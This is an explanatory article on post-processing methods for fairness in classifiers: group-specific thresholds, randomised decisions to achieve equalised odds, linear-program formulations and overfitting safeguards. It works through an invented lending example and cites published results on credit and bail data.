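# Post-processing for fairness: group thresholds, equalised odds, calibration and reject-option classification, and how little they overfit

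## Scores, thresholds and error rates: the background

Post-processing for fairness is a family of machine learning methods that change the outputs of a trained classifier so that its decisions treat groups of people, such as men and women, more alike. A classifier is a program that learns from past cases to sort new ones into two classes, such as borrowers who will repay and borrowers who will not. Post-processing does not change the trained classifier itself, which is called the base model. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave the field its standard methods, and Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, credit that work with launching hundreds of papers that tried to improve on it.

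### A lender's classifier

A bank must decide on a loan before it knows whether the applicant will repay. Its base model uses what the bank does know, such as income and credit history, to produce a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. The bank then sets a threshold and lends to everyone who scores at or above it. Commercial credit scores serve the same purpose on a different scale. The FICO scores that Hardt and colleagues analysed run from 300 to 850, and American lenders commonly required at least 620 for a prime-rate loan.

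The right threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that lending to a defaulter costs the bank c times as much as turning away someone who would have repaid. If the scores are accurate probabilities of repayment, lending to an applicant with score s has an expected cost of (1 − s) × c and refusing has an expected cost of s, so lending is cheaper when s is above c/(c + 1). Equal costs give a threshold of 0.5. In *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a lender for whom a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns, which puts the threshold at 6/7, or about 0.86. The formula does not include the applicant's group. Cruz and Hardt prove that if the scores are accurate probabilities within every group, a lender who cares only about cost will use the same threshold for all of them. A bank with such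 scores therefore accepts some cost if it moves the threshold for one group to make its decisions fairer.

Two rates describe how a threshold performs. The true positive rate is the share of people who would repay who get the loan. The false positive rate is the share of people who would default who get it anyway. Lowering the threshold can only raise both, so the bank reaches more good borrowers at the price of more bad loans. A third number, the base rate, is the share of a group that would repay, and together the three fix the overall error:

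error = base rate × (1 − true positive rate) + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

"Positive" means repayment throughout this example. Models built to predict default often call default the positive class, which swaps false positives and false negatives. *Classification* warns that this switch often causes confusion.

### Two groups of borrowers

Now suppose the bank's applicants fall into two equally large groups, A and B, and half of each group would repay. The table uses invented, round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

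| Threshold | Group A: true positive rate | Group A: false positive rate | Group B: true positive rate | Group B: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 50% | 8% | 30% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 65% | 12% | 45% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 90% | 35% | 80% | 40% |

Repayers and defaulters each make up half of each group. With a shared threshold of 0.5, the bank turns away 20% of the repayers in group A and lends to 20% of the defaulters, so the error rate for A is 20%. In group B, it turns away 40% of the repayers and lends to 20% of the defaulters, so the error rate is 30%.

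Each group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve joins the points given by its rows, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. The curve starts at the corner where nobody gets a loan and ends at the corner where everybody does. A score that carried no information would trace the straight diagonal between those corners, because it would approve repayers and defaulters at the same rate. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly picked repayer has a higher score than a randomly picked defaulter.

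A's curve lies above B's. At a false positive rate of 20%, the bank can approve 80% of the borrowers in A who would repay, but only 60% of those in B. The two groups repay equally often, so the whole gap comes from the score, which separates repayers from defaulters less well in B. Hardt and colleagues found a similar gap in real FICO data, where the scores were most accurate for white borrowers. They stress that a lower curve means the score predicts less well for a group, not that the group defaults more often. Post-processing changes only how the bank acts on the scores, so it cannot make them more informative about B.

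### Four definitions of fairness

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical definitions of a fair classifier, and four of them are common in post-processing. In the formulas below, D is the decision (1 for a loan), Y the outcome (1 for repayment), S the score and G the group.

Demographic parity requires that every group get the positive decision at the same rate: P(D = 1 | G = g) is the same for all g. It appeals to people who think every group has an equal claim to what is being allocated. With the shared threshold of 0.5, half of group A and 40% of group B get a loan, so the bank misses parity by 10 percentage points. A well-known weakness of the definition is that it does not depend on which members of each group get the loans. A bank could choose carefully in A and at random in B, and still satisfy it as long as the approval rates matched. Where base rates differ, demographic parity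 also rules out a perfect classifier, one that lends to exactly those who will repay. Hardt and colleagues proposed their own two definitions partly for that reason.

Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in every group, so that P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = g) does not vary with g. The idea is that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. In the example, 80% of the borrowers who would repay in group A get a loan, compared with 60% in group B, a gap of 20 percentage points.

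Equalised odds also requires the false positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = g), to be the same for all groups. Its supporters want no group to bear more of the model's mistakes than another. Cruz and Hardt measure a breach of equalised odds by the larger of the gaps between groups in true and false positive rates. At a threshold of 0.5, the false positive rates happen to be equal, at 20%, so the breach is the gap in true positive rates, which is again 20 points.

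Calibration within groups is a condition on the scores, not the decisions. It requires P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s for every score s and group g. If it holds, about 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 repay, so a loan officer can read a 0.7 the same way whichever group the applicant belongs to. When base rates differ between groups, calibration within groups conflicts with equal error rates.

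All the criteria except demographic parity treat the recorded outcome as correct, but someone chose how to define it. In the FICO data, a person counted as a defaulter if they left a debt unpaid for at least 90 days on at least one account within a period of 18 to 24 months. The record can also reflect past injustice, in which case equalising error rates measured against it does little good. *Classification* accepts this objection but argues that it applies equally to any use of supervised learning on the same data, fair or not.

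### The data, the training or the outputs

A developer who finds gaps like these can act at three points. Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by giving some people's records more weight or by altering the features until they no longer reveal group membership. In-processing adds a fairness constraint to the model's training. Post-processing changes the model's outputs. These categories are not entirely distinct. *Post-processing Algorithms*, a page of Hilde Weerts's online course book, also includes a method that relabels the end points of a trained decision tree, though this requires access to the model's internals. Methods that adjust thresholds, decisions or scores do not need that access.

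Post-processing, which adjusts a model's outputs, is the least studied of the three approaches. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers 341 publications, of which 212 used in-processing, 123 pre-processing and 56 post-processing, with some papers counted more than once. Post-processing was also less common than pre-processing in the GitHub projects examined in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025), where 17.2% used post-processing and 37.9% used pre-processing.

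Enforcing fairness earlier than post-processing has advantages. If an organisation enforces it in data before publishing them, people who later train models on the data need no special expertise. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) makes this case for its own method, but concedes that two in-processing methods, which enforce fairness during training, achieved better trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. This is to be expected, since such methods pursue both aims at once, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also reports that in-processing typically gives the best trade-off.

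It is less clear that the advantage has to carry over to a comparison with post-processing. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) asked which decision rules give the best possible trade-off when a bank may use any rule, including one that depends on group. For a wide range of fairness measures, the best rules were group-specific cut-offs on the applicant's probability of success. The limit they derived is the same for pre-, in- and post-processing methods. In one of their examples, an in-processing method arrived at group-specific cut-offs without ever seeing the group attribute. However, the theorem is about true probabilities and a bank has only estimates, so results in practice depend heavily on the quality of the base model's scores.

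The reasons for adjusting a model's outputs are mostly practical. A bank that buys its scores from a vendor cannot retrain the vendor's model or look inside it, so post-processing may be its only option. Post-processing treats the model as a black box, which *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) names as its main attraction. The bank needs scores, group memberships and outcomes for a set of past applicants to fit the adjustment, but only a new applicant's score and group to apply it. The same code works with any base model that produces scores.

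The adjustment is also fast. Cruz and Hardt timed the alternatives on large census datasets and found that solving for the adjustment usually took a few seconds. Most of the added time was spent computing the scores it uses. Two of the training-time methods they tried took ten to a hundred times as long to fit, but a third, FairGBM, added little to the time for an ordinary model, so the time saved depends on which method the adjustment is compared with.

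A common objection to post-processing is that the resulting classifier explicitly uses group membership. Hardt and colleagues themselves recommended post-processing only when a developer can no longer invest in better features and more data, because adjusting a poor score for fairness still produces a poor classifier.

### Overfitting and the three-way split

Post-processing can overfit because it fits thresholds to data, even if only a handful of them. Overfitting means doing better on the data used for fitting than on new data. The word usually refers to accuracy, but fairness can overfit too. For example, thresholds that exactly equalise true positive rates between groups among last year's applicants will leave some gap among this year's, even if the population has not changed.

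Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, measure fairness overfitting as unfairness on new data minus unfairness on the training data. They tested neural networks trained on COMPAS, a dataset about American criminal defendants and whether they reoffended, with gender as the group attribute. The gap appeared with ordinary training and with three training-time fairness methods, and was most noticeable when there were few training examples. Some of the fairness methods narrowed it slightly, while others widened it, in certain cases doubling it. Cruz and Hardt left COMPAS out of their own experiments because other researchers had found measurement biases in it and leakage of the outcome into the inputs. Those faults affect what the labels mean more than whether a result carries over from one part of the records to another, so the basic finding probably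 still holds.

A neural network has far more parameters to fit than a pair of thresholds, so the result does not transfer directly to post-processing. Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside, arguing that with two reasonably balanced groups, the few quantities their method needs can be estimated very accurately.

The usual safeguard is to divide the labelled data into three parts, with no person in more than one. The bank fits the base model on the training set, fits the post-processing on the adjustment set, and uses the test set only to measure the result. The base model's scores tend to fit the people it was trained on better than new people, so if the bank reused the training set for the adjustment, it would be correcting error rates that its future applicants will not have. The test set also needs to be separate from the adjustment set, because the bank chose its thresholds to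 close the gap on the adjustment set, and a small gap there is no evidence about anyone else.

Cruz and Hardt use 60% of each census dataset for training, 20% for adjustment (which they call validation) and 20% for testing. Their income dataset has 1.6 million records, so they have about 320,000 to fit the adjustment on. With the same split, a bank with 5,000 past loans would have 1,000. If its borrowers resembled those in the table, these 1,000 would divide into four cells of about 250, each containing the people in one group who share a true outcome. Each error rate comes from a single cell, so the bank would estimate group B's true positive rate from only the 250 or so people in B who repaid.

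## Setting a separate threshold for each group

A bank can close a gap in true positive rates by giving each group its own threshold. In the running example, with a shared threshold of 0.5, the bank approves 80% of the borrowers in group A who would repay and 60% of those in group B. If it keeps A's threshold at 0.5 and lowers B's to 0.4, it approves 80% of the borrowers who would repay in each group and satisfies equal opportunity.

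The change also raises B's false positive rate from 20% to 40%. Suppose each group has 500 applicants. The lower threshold approves 100 more applicants from B, of whom 50 repay and 50 default. The bank turns away 50 fewer good borrowers but makes 50 more bad loans, so the error rate stays at 30% in B, 20% in A and 25% overall.

A bank that loses more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan would lose money on this change. A bank for which the two amounts are equal would break even, but only because the invented scores are slightly too low. Half of the people in B who score between 0.4 and 0.5 repay, although their scores put their chances below half. With accurate scores, most of the new borrowers would default and the total error would rise.

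### Finding the thresholds

For demographic parity, the bank can find its thresholds in four steps:

1. Pick a target approval rate, such as 50%.
2. Sort each group's members in the adjustment set by score, highest first, and count down to the target share. The score of the last person counted is that group's threshold.
3. Use the recorded outcomes to work out the loss, meaning the total cost of the mistakes these thresholds make.
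4. Repeat with other targets and keep the thresholds with the lowest loss.

Equal opportunity changes only the second step. The bank sorts just the people who repaid, so setting the threshold 80% of the way down that list gives a true positive rate of 80%.

If the rates in the example change evenly between the rows of the table, the total error is 26.75% at a target true positive rate of 65% and 25% at a target of 80%. The error rises again at higher targets. The loss is a convex function of the true positive rate, falling to a minimum and then rising, so the bank does not have to try every target. Hardt and colleagues use a ternary search, which compares the loss at two targets, discards the part of the range beyond the worse one, and repeats.

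One fixed threshold per group is enough for equal opportunity if the scores are continuous, so that no sizeable share of a group has exactly the same score. As the threshold falls from 1 to 0, the group's true positive rate climbs from 0 to 100% without a jump, passing through every possible target. In a real adjustment set, the rate climbs in small steps, which are 0.4 percentage points each with 250 repayers in group B. Equalised odds also requires the false positive rates to match. One threshold per group usually cannot match both rates, so equalised odds generally needs some randomness.

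Tied scores cause larger jumps in the approval rate. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic (2021), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models*, give an example that works in whole numbers with 120 people. One group has 50 members, of whom 20 are certain to have the positive outcome and 30 are certain not to. The other has 70 members, of whom 40 have a 50% chance and 30 have no chance. The most accurate rule that satisfies demographic parity approves the 20 certain positives, which is 40% of their group. It must then approve 40% of the other group, which is 28 people, all from the 40 with a 50% chance. Those 40 have the same score, so no threshold can select just 28 of them, and the rule has to choose at random.

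Demographic parity also has a shortcut. If the scores are accurate probabilities and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a single number t determines both thresholds. FairBayes works this way, and *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) builds its own method on FairBayes. The group with the higher approval rate gets a threshold of 1/2 + t/(2p), and the other group gets 1/2 − t/(2p), where p is each group's own share of all applicants. The bank chooses the largest gap in approval rates that it will accept, and a binary search finds the smallest t that keeps the gap within that limit. The smaller group's threshold moves further, because one extra loan changes its approval rate by more. If the bank later wants a smaller gap, it only has to repeat the search.

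In the running example the groups are the same size, so the thresholds are 0.5 + t for A and 0.5 − t for B. They reach parity at about 0.53 and 0.47, where the bank approves 46% of each group and the total error is 25.6%. The four-step search does slightly better with thresholds of 0.5 for A and 0.45 for B, which approve half of each group with an error of 25%. The shortcut does worse because it treats B's scores as accurate when they are too low.

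*The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) derives the best rules for narrowing a gap between groups without necessarily closing it. When the rule can use group membership, demographic parity shifts each group's threshold by a constant, because each approved loan raises its group's approval rate by the same amount. Under equal opportunity, an approved loan raises the true positive rate only if the borrower repays, so the correction multiplies the score instead of adding to it. The result is still one constant threshold per group.

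They also showed that each decision the fairness requirement reverses adds a cost equal to the distance between that person's true probability of repaying and the threshold the bank would have chosen on cost alone. If that threshold is 50%, reversing a decision about someone with a 49% chance of repaying costs almost nothing, but reversing one about someone with a 10% chance is expensive.

### Why no other rule does better

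A more elaborate rule might look again at each applicant's income and credit history and meet the same fairness criterion at a lower cost. Hardt and colleagues proved that this is impossible if the score is ideal, meaning that it equals the true probability of repayment given everything the bank knows, including the applicant's group. Their proof turns any competing rule into one that uses only the score and the group:

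1. Take any rule that meets the criterion, however complicated.
2. When a new applicant arrives, pick a random person with the same score and group, and give the applicant the decision that the complicated rule would give that person.
3. Among people with the same ideal score and group, the other details carry no further information about who will repay. The substitution therefore leaves the approval rates of repayers and defaulters unchanged in every group.
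4. The new rule has the same error rates and the same loss as the old one, and it still meets the criterion.

The argument applies to any criterion that depends only on decisions, outcomes and groups, including demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. It does not show how the rule should use the score. For demographic parity, once the approval rate is fixed, the bank loses least by approving the highest scorers in each group.

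Under equal opportunity, the best rule for each group must be a threshold, because any rule that passes over higher scores for lower ones within a group can be improved by swapping some of its decisions. For example, a bank might lend to 80 people with a 50% chance of repaying and refuse 50 people in the same group with an 80% chance. If it reversed both decisions, it would lose 40 repayers and 40 defaulters, and gain 40 repayers and 10 defaulters. The true positive rate would stay the same, and the bank would have 30 fewer bad loans.

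In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues used this reasoning in a formal proof about courts deciding whether to detain defendants before trial. They required equal detention rates among defendants who would not reoffend, which is equal opportunity if release counts as the positive decision. They also proved that group thresholds remain optimal when the court allows a small gap between the groups' rates. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) derives the same form of rule for demographic parity, including when false positives and false negatives are weighted differently.

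Approving everyone above a threshold is not the best rule for every criterion, however. Equal precision requires that the same share of approved applicants repay in every group. Suppose the required share is 70%, but 80% of one group would repay. Approving the whole group gives a precision of 80%, and approving only its top scorers gives an even higher one. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proves that the bank can then approve the most people at the required precision by accepting everyone below a cut-off, which means refusing the group's safest applicants.

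Real scores are never ideal, so Hardt and colleagues also proved a near-optimality theorem. It compares the best fair rule based on the actual score with the best fair rule based on the ideal one:

expected loss with the actual score ≤ expected loss with the ideal score + 2√2 × d

Here d measures how far apart the two scores are. It is the largest difference, across all thresholds and group-label cells, between the share of a cell that lies above the threshold under one score and the share under the other. If d is one percentage point, the actual score adds at most 2.8 percentage points of error. If d is ten points, the limit is 28 points, which is too loose to be much use. A bank cannot calculate d, because nobody observes the ideal score, so it cannot use the theorem to certify a particular model. The theorem is still a good reason to fit the base model well before adjusting it.

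Alabdulmohsin and Lucic give a similar bound for their method, which aims for demographic parity and randomises decisions near the threshold. The extra error grows with the average distance between the base model's probabilities and the true ones. Other terms in the bound depend on the amount of data and on how widely the method randomises.

### What group thresholds cost in lending and bail

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They divided the people into four groups: Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic and black. They assumed a lender that breaks even on borrowers with an 82% chance of not defaulting, so a bad loan costs it about 4.6 times as much as turning down a good one. They calculated the lender's profit under five policies.

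| Policy | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| One shared threshold | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The most profitable policy already used different thresholds, because the score at which 82% of people avoid default differed slightly between groups. Using one shared threshold instead reduced profit by only 0.7%. Under both policies, however, it was much harder for black borrowers who would not default to get a loan than for non-defaulters in other groups. Demographic parity reversed that pattern.

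Equal opportunity gave up 7.2% of the profit, compared with 30.2% for demographic parity. It also gave up much less than equalised odds, because it let the lender benefit from its more accurate scores for white borrowers. Equalised odds prevents this by holding every group to the accuracy that the lender can achieve for the group it predicts worst.

These percentages illustrate the method and are not a forecast for a real bank. Hardt and colleagues counted a default on any of a person's accounts, which is far more common than a default on one new loan. A person with a score of 620 had an 18% chance of defaulting on at least one account, but only about a 2% chance of defaulting on a new loan. They chose the broader measure because it makes the differences between the criteria clearer. They also set the thresholds and calculated the profits from the same data, so they did not test how well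 the thresholds work for new borrowers.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured the effects of fairness constraints on separate data. They fitted a risk model and a set of thresholds on 70% of a sample of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, measured the results on the other 30%, and averaged over 100 random splits. Every policy detained 30% of defendants. With a single threshold, the court would detain 32% of the black defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, and 14% of the white defendants who did not. Equalising those rates increased violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%, and 14% of the people detained were low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released. Demographic parity increased violent crime by an estimated 9%, and 17% of the people it detained were low-risk. The study counted a violent crime only when it led to an arrest,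 so any bias in whom the police arrest also biases these estimates.

### The objection that equal risks deserve equal treatment

With thresholds of 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, the bank refuses an applicant from A who scores 0.45 but lends to an applicant from B with the same score. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that this is usually the wrong way to pursue fairness. It recommends that the bank estimate each person's risk as accurately as it can, using group membership where that helps, and then apply one threshold to everyone.

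They argue that a gap in error rates does not show that anyone has been treated unfairly, because an error rate depends on how risk is distributed within a group as well as on how the bank makes its decisions. For example, the bank might know everyone's exact probability of repaying in two new groups, C and D. In C, half the people have a 90% chance and half have a 10% chance. In D, half have a 60% chance and half have a 40% chance. Half of each group will repay, and a threshold of 0.5 approves half of each group. The bank treats everyone with the same risk in the same way, but the true positive rate is 90% in C and 60% in D, and the false positive rate is 10% in C and 40% in D.

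Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Whether a threshold is fair depends on how it treats people at the margin, whose scores are close to it, but an error rate averages over everyone on both sides of it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make the same point with simulated populations that have equal average risk.

Corbett-Davies and Goel add that group thresholds can hurt the people they are meant to help. A borrower who defaults faces fees, penalties and worse access to credit later. In the running example, lowering B's threshold adds one default for every additional loan repaid. If the costs and benefits of lending fall mainly within each community, and are about the same for everyone, the single threshold that is best overall is also best for each community.

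The strength of the objection depends on why a score is less informative for one group. D's probabilities may sit near the middle because its members' finances really are harder to predict, or because the bank has poorer records on them. In the second case, many of the people with a "40% chance" are reliable borrowers whom the bank cannot identify, and a shared threshold makes them bear the consequences of its lack of information. Hardt and colleagues had already argued in 2016 that equal opportunity moves that burden to the decision maker, here the bank, which can reduce it by collecting better data. Without such a requirement, they added, collecting better data on a small group may never be worth the expense. The argument is reasonable, but they provide no evidence that lenders respond to these incentives.

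Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a shared threshold can also conceal deliberate discrimination, if the scores are made with less care for one group. They imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. In both racial groups, 20% of defendants would reoffend. The official uses prior arrests to sort black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores that information for white defendants and gives them all a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated in both groups, but a shared threshold of 30% detains the high-risk black defendants and releases every white defendant, whatever their actual risk.

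Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a single threshold is not always right. A wrongful detention might do more harm in one community than in another. Lending more to a poorer group might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, and a diverse student body might benefit all students. Biased records can also make equal scores misleading. If the police arrest black people more often for the same minor offences, a model trained on arrests will overstate their risk. In such cases, Corbett-Davies and Goel would rather choose a better outcome to predict, such as arrests for violent crime, or weigh the costs and benefits directly. They do not think equalising error rates is the right remedy.

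Statistics on scores, groups and outcomes are not enough to decide which side is right in a given case. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations with identical statistics. In one, the most accurate score uses a stand-in for group membership, such as the language a person speaks at home, so equalising the error rates removes a form of profiling. In the other, the score uses only something directly relevant to repayment, such as income, so equalising the error rates introduces a form of affirmative action. A bank therefore needs to know why its score works less well for a group before it decides that separate thresholds are fair. The case for them is much stronger when the cause is missing information that the bank could obtain.

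### When the number of positive decisions is fixed

So far the bank has been free to make more loans, but many organisations have a fixed capacity, such as a hospital's beds or a school's places. Group thresholds are still the best rule in this setting. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that their results hold when a court must detain a fixed number of people.

The procedure is also simpler, because the organisation doesn't have to search for the lowest loss. It lowers the thresholds together, keeping the true positive rates equal, until it has used all its places. Each step down can only raise the number selected, so there is one solution, apart from ties. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, applied this method to four real public policy problems. They used one period's data to decide how many people to select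 from each group, then checked the result on a later period. Group thresholds consistently removed the disparities, while many of the other methods they tried gave inconsistent results.

With a fixed budget, giving more loans to one group means giving fewer to another. With a shared threshold of 0.5, the bank in the running example makes 250 loans in A and 200 in B. If it can afford only 450 loans in total, equal opportunity requires a true positive rate of about 69% in both groups. The bank then makes about 207 loans in A and 243 in B, and the number of loans repaid falls from 350 to about 343. B now receives more loans than A, even though the two groups are the same size and repay equally often. This is because the bank is worse at identifying good borrowers in B, so it has to make more loans there to reach the same share of them.

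*Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) proved that when base rates are equal, equal opportunity can send most of a scarce resource to the group that the decision maker knows less about. Suppose a clinic has 26 specialist appointments and two equally large groups of patients, and 2% of each group are ill. In the first group, the clinic can identify patients with a 50% chance of being ill. In the second, it cannot tell patients apart, so each has a 2% chance. Equal opportunity requires the clinic to find equal numbers of ill patients in the two groups, so it must give 25 appointments to the second group and one to the first. It can then expect to find one ill patient in total, compared with 13 if it gave all 26 appointments to the first group. The ratio between these totals grows as the illness becomes rarer, and the paper shows that it has no upper limit.

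They propose a weaker criterion, achievable equal opportunity. It compares the number of ill patients found in each group with the number the clinic could have found by giving that group every appointment. In the example, this splits the appointments evenly and finds between six and seven ill patients. With m groups, the criterion always preserves at least 1/m of the best possible result. This guarantee is useful for two groups, but with fifty groups it is only 2%.

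The loss can also be small in practice. *Signed Exposure* (2026) examines how to divide a fixed amount of algorithmic attention between two groups. Moving from the most productive division to an equal one reduced the total yield by 0.2% to 2.3%. The groups differed on average, but the last people selected from each were almost equally receptive, so replacing some people from one group with people from the other had little effect on the total.

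Some organisations cannot use group thresholds, often for legal reasons. In *Operationalizing Fairness*, Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026) studied what a single threshold can achieve when the number of people selected is strictly limited. They tested 9,000 combinations of datasets, models and priorities, including different weights on fairness, with capacity to select at most a quarter of people. In 80.8% of them, the capacity limit alone determined the threshold, so small changes in the weight on fairness would have had no effect. With a single threshold, the gap in true positive rates was 25 percentage points between men and women in income data and 32 points between black and other defendants in COMPAS.

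Singh and colleagues also report that demographic parity and equalised odds performed very badly under the same limit, and that selection under equalised odds identified about as many positive cases as a random draw. That result does not count against group thresholds, because an organisation that can select a quarter of its applicants could select the top-scoring quarter of each group, which satisfies demographic parity and still makes full use of the ranking within each group.

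## Changing decisions at random to equalise odds

Equalised odds requires all groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, which puts them at a single point on the ROC plot. A fixed threshold puts a group on its own ROC curve, so fixed thresholds can satisfy equalised odds only where the groups' curves meet.

In the running example, the two curves meet only at the corners, where the bank lends to nobody or to everybody. Other groups' curves may cross in between, but lending at that point can mean too many bad loans or too few good ones. With three or more groups, all the curves would have to pass through the same point. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024) consider this highly unlikely in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*.

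Hardt and colleagues solved the problem by having the bank change some decisions at random in the group it predicts better, until its error rates are the same in both groups.

### Flipping finished decisions

The simplest version needs only the base model's decisions, not its scores. For each group g, the bank chooses two probabilities:

- p₁(g) = Pr(new decision = 1 | old decision = 1, group g), the share of approvals it keeps
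- p₀(g) = Pr(new decision = 1 | old decision = 0, group g), the share of refusals it turns into approvals

Two groups therefore need four probabilities. The flip probability is 1 − p₁(g) for an approval and p₀(g) for a refusal. The bank cannot know who will repay, so it applies the same probabilities to repayers and defaulters, and the group's new error rates are:

new true positive rate = p₁ × old true positive rate + p₀ × (1 − old true positive rate)

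new false positive rate = p₁ × old false positive rate + p₀ × (1 − old false positive rate)

Subtracting one line from the other shows what flipping does to the quality of the decisions:

new true positive rate − new false positive rate = (p₁ − p₀) × (old true positive rate − old false positive rate)

The difference between the two rates measures how well the decisions separate repayers from defaulters. Flipping decisions cannot increase this difference, because p₁ − p₀ cannot exceed 1.

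The bank then looks for the four probabilities with the lowest expected cost, subject to three conditions:

- the new true positive rates are equal
- the new false positive rates are equal
- every probability lies between 0 and 1

The cost and both rates are sums of the unknown probabilities multiplied by known numbers, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The known numbers are each group's size, base rate and old error rates, which the bank estimates from the adjustment set. A solution always exists, because approving everyone or refusing everyone satisfies the conditions.

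At a threshold of 0.5, both groups in the running example have a false positive rate of 20%, but the true positive rate is 80% in A and 60% in B. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the cheapest solution leaves B alone and moves A to B's point. The bank keeps 73.3% of its approvals in A and turns 6.7% of its refusals there into approvals:

new true positive rate in A = 0.733 × 80% + 0.067 × 20% = 60%

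new false positive rate in A = 0.733 × 20% + 0.067 × 80% = 20%

Suppose again that A has 500 applicants. The bank withdraws about 67 of its 250 approvals, 53 of them from people who would have repaid. It also approves about 17 people it had refused, 13 of whom will default. After these 83 reversals, the bank makes 50 fewer good loans and the same number of bad ones as before. The error rate in A rises from 20% to 30%, while B's stays at 30%, so the overall error rate rises from 25% to 30%.

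An equivalent procedure makes the loss of information easier to see. The bank could ignore the model for a randomly chosen third of the applicants in A and approve 20% of those people at random. This gives the same two probabilities, 73.3% and 6.7%.

Equal error rates do not guarantee equal precision, the share of approved applicants who repay. If half of A but only a quarter of B would repay, the rates above give a precision of 75% in A and 50% in B. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) uses randomised post-processing as a benchmark, equalising the error rates first to isolate the remaining conflict with equal precision.

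### Randomised thresholds

A bank that has the scores can choose more carefully which decisions to randomise. For each group it sets a lower and an upper threshold. It refuses everyone below the lower one, approves everyone at or above the upper one, and approves the people in between with a fixed probability.

This is the same as choosing at random between a lower and an upper threshold for each applicant. The group's error rates are then a weighted average of the rates at the two thresholds, so they lie on the straight line between the two corresponding points on its ROC curve. By choosing different thresholds and probabilities, the bank can reach any point between the curve and the diagonal. If the curve has a dip, the bank can also reach the straight line across the dip, which lies above the curve.

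To bring A to B's point, for example, the bank could approve everyone in A who scores at least 0.7, which includes 50% of the repayers and 8% of the defaulters. If A's rates change evenly between the rows of the table and from the last row down to a threshold of 0, another 44% of the repayers and 53% of the defaulters score between 0.24 and 0.7. The bank could approve 23% of the people in that range at random, which would bring the totals to 60% and 20%.

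Equalised odds needs one point that every group can reach. The feasible region is therefore the overlap of the regions under all the groups' curves, and adding a group can shrink it but never enlarge it. At each false positive rate, the worst-predicted group sets the highest true positive rate that all groups can share. In the running example, that group is always B. A better model for A would not help the bank, because it would have to discard the improvement, but a better model for B would raise the limit for both groups.

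The FICO data show the same effect. Small and colleagues found that Hispanic borrowers had the lowest curve at the best feasible point, so they faced a single fixed threshold, while decisions for white, black and Asian borrowers were partly random. Hardt and colleagues noted that equalised odds also made lending more cautious, so loans became slightly harder to get for non-defaulters in every group.

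The bank can also combine the two methods by moving a group's threshold and then flipping some decisions at random. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, point out that Hardt and colleagues used thresholds and flipping separately, which limits the achievable error rates. Their method finds the best feasible rates with a linear program and then chooses the combination that needs the fewest random flips. In the running example, the bank could raise A's threshold to about 0.67 and approve a random 12% of A's applicants below it. This would flip the decisions of 8% of A's applicants, compared with 17% when the threshold stays at 0.5.

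Jiang and Dobriban tested the method by requiring gaps of at most 5 percentage points between groups on four fairness criteria at once: approval rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and precision. The method randomly reversed about 6% of decisions on COMPAS and 3% on census income data with five groups. Accuracy fell by more than that, from 68% to 61% on COMPAS and from 79% to 69% on the income data. Most of that loss came from the criteria themselves, since even a benchmark that chose its adjustment using the test data, which no real developer could do, reached only 62% and 69%.

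### Allowing a small gap

Making error rates exactly equal across groups lowers accuracy, and much of the loss comes from closing the last few percentage points of the gap. Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that lets groups' error rates differ by up to a chosen amount r. They needed it to compare fairness methods at the same level of unfairness, and they released it as open-source software because popular packages offered only exact equality.

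The unknowns are now the error rates themselves. Each group g has a false positive rate F(g) and a true positive rate T(g). The program minimises

cost of a false positive × share of defaulters × F + cost of a false negative × share of repayers × (1 − T)

where F is the average of the groups' false positive rates, weighted by how many of the defaulters belong to each group, and T is the average of their true positive rates, weighted in the same way by repayers. The conditions are:

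- the point (F(g), T(g)) lies in the region that group g can reach
- for every pair of groups, the false positive rates differ by at most r
- for every pair of groups, the true positive rates differ by at most r

An adjustment set gives each group a finite number of ROC points, so each region is a polygon and the problem stays linear. After solving the program for the best rates, the bank works out the thresholds and any probabilities needed to produce them.

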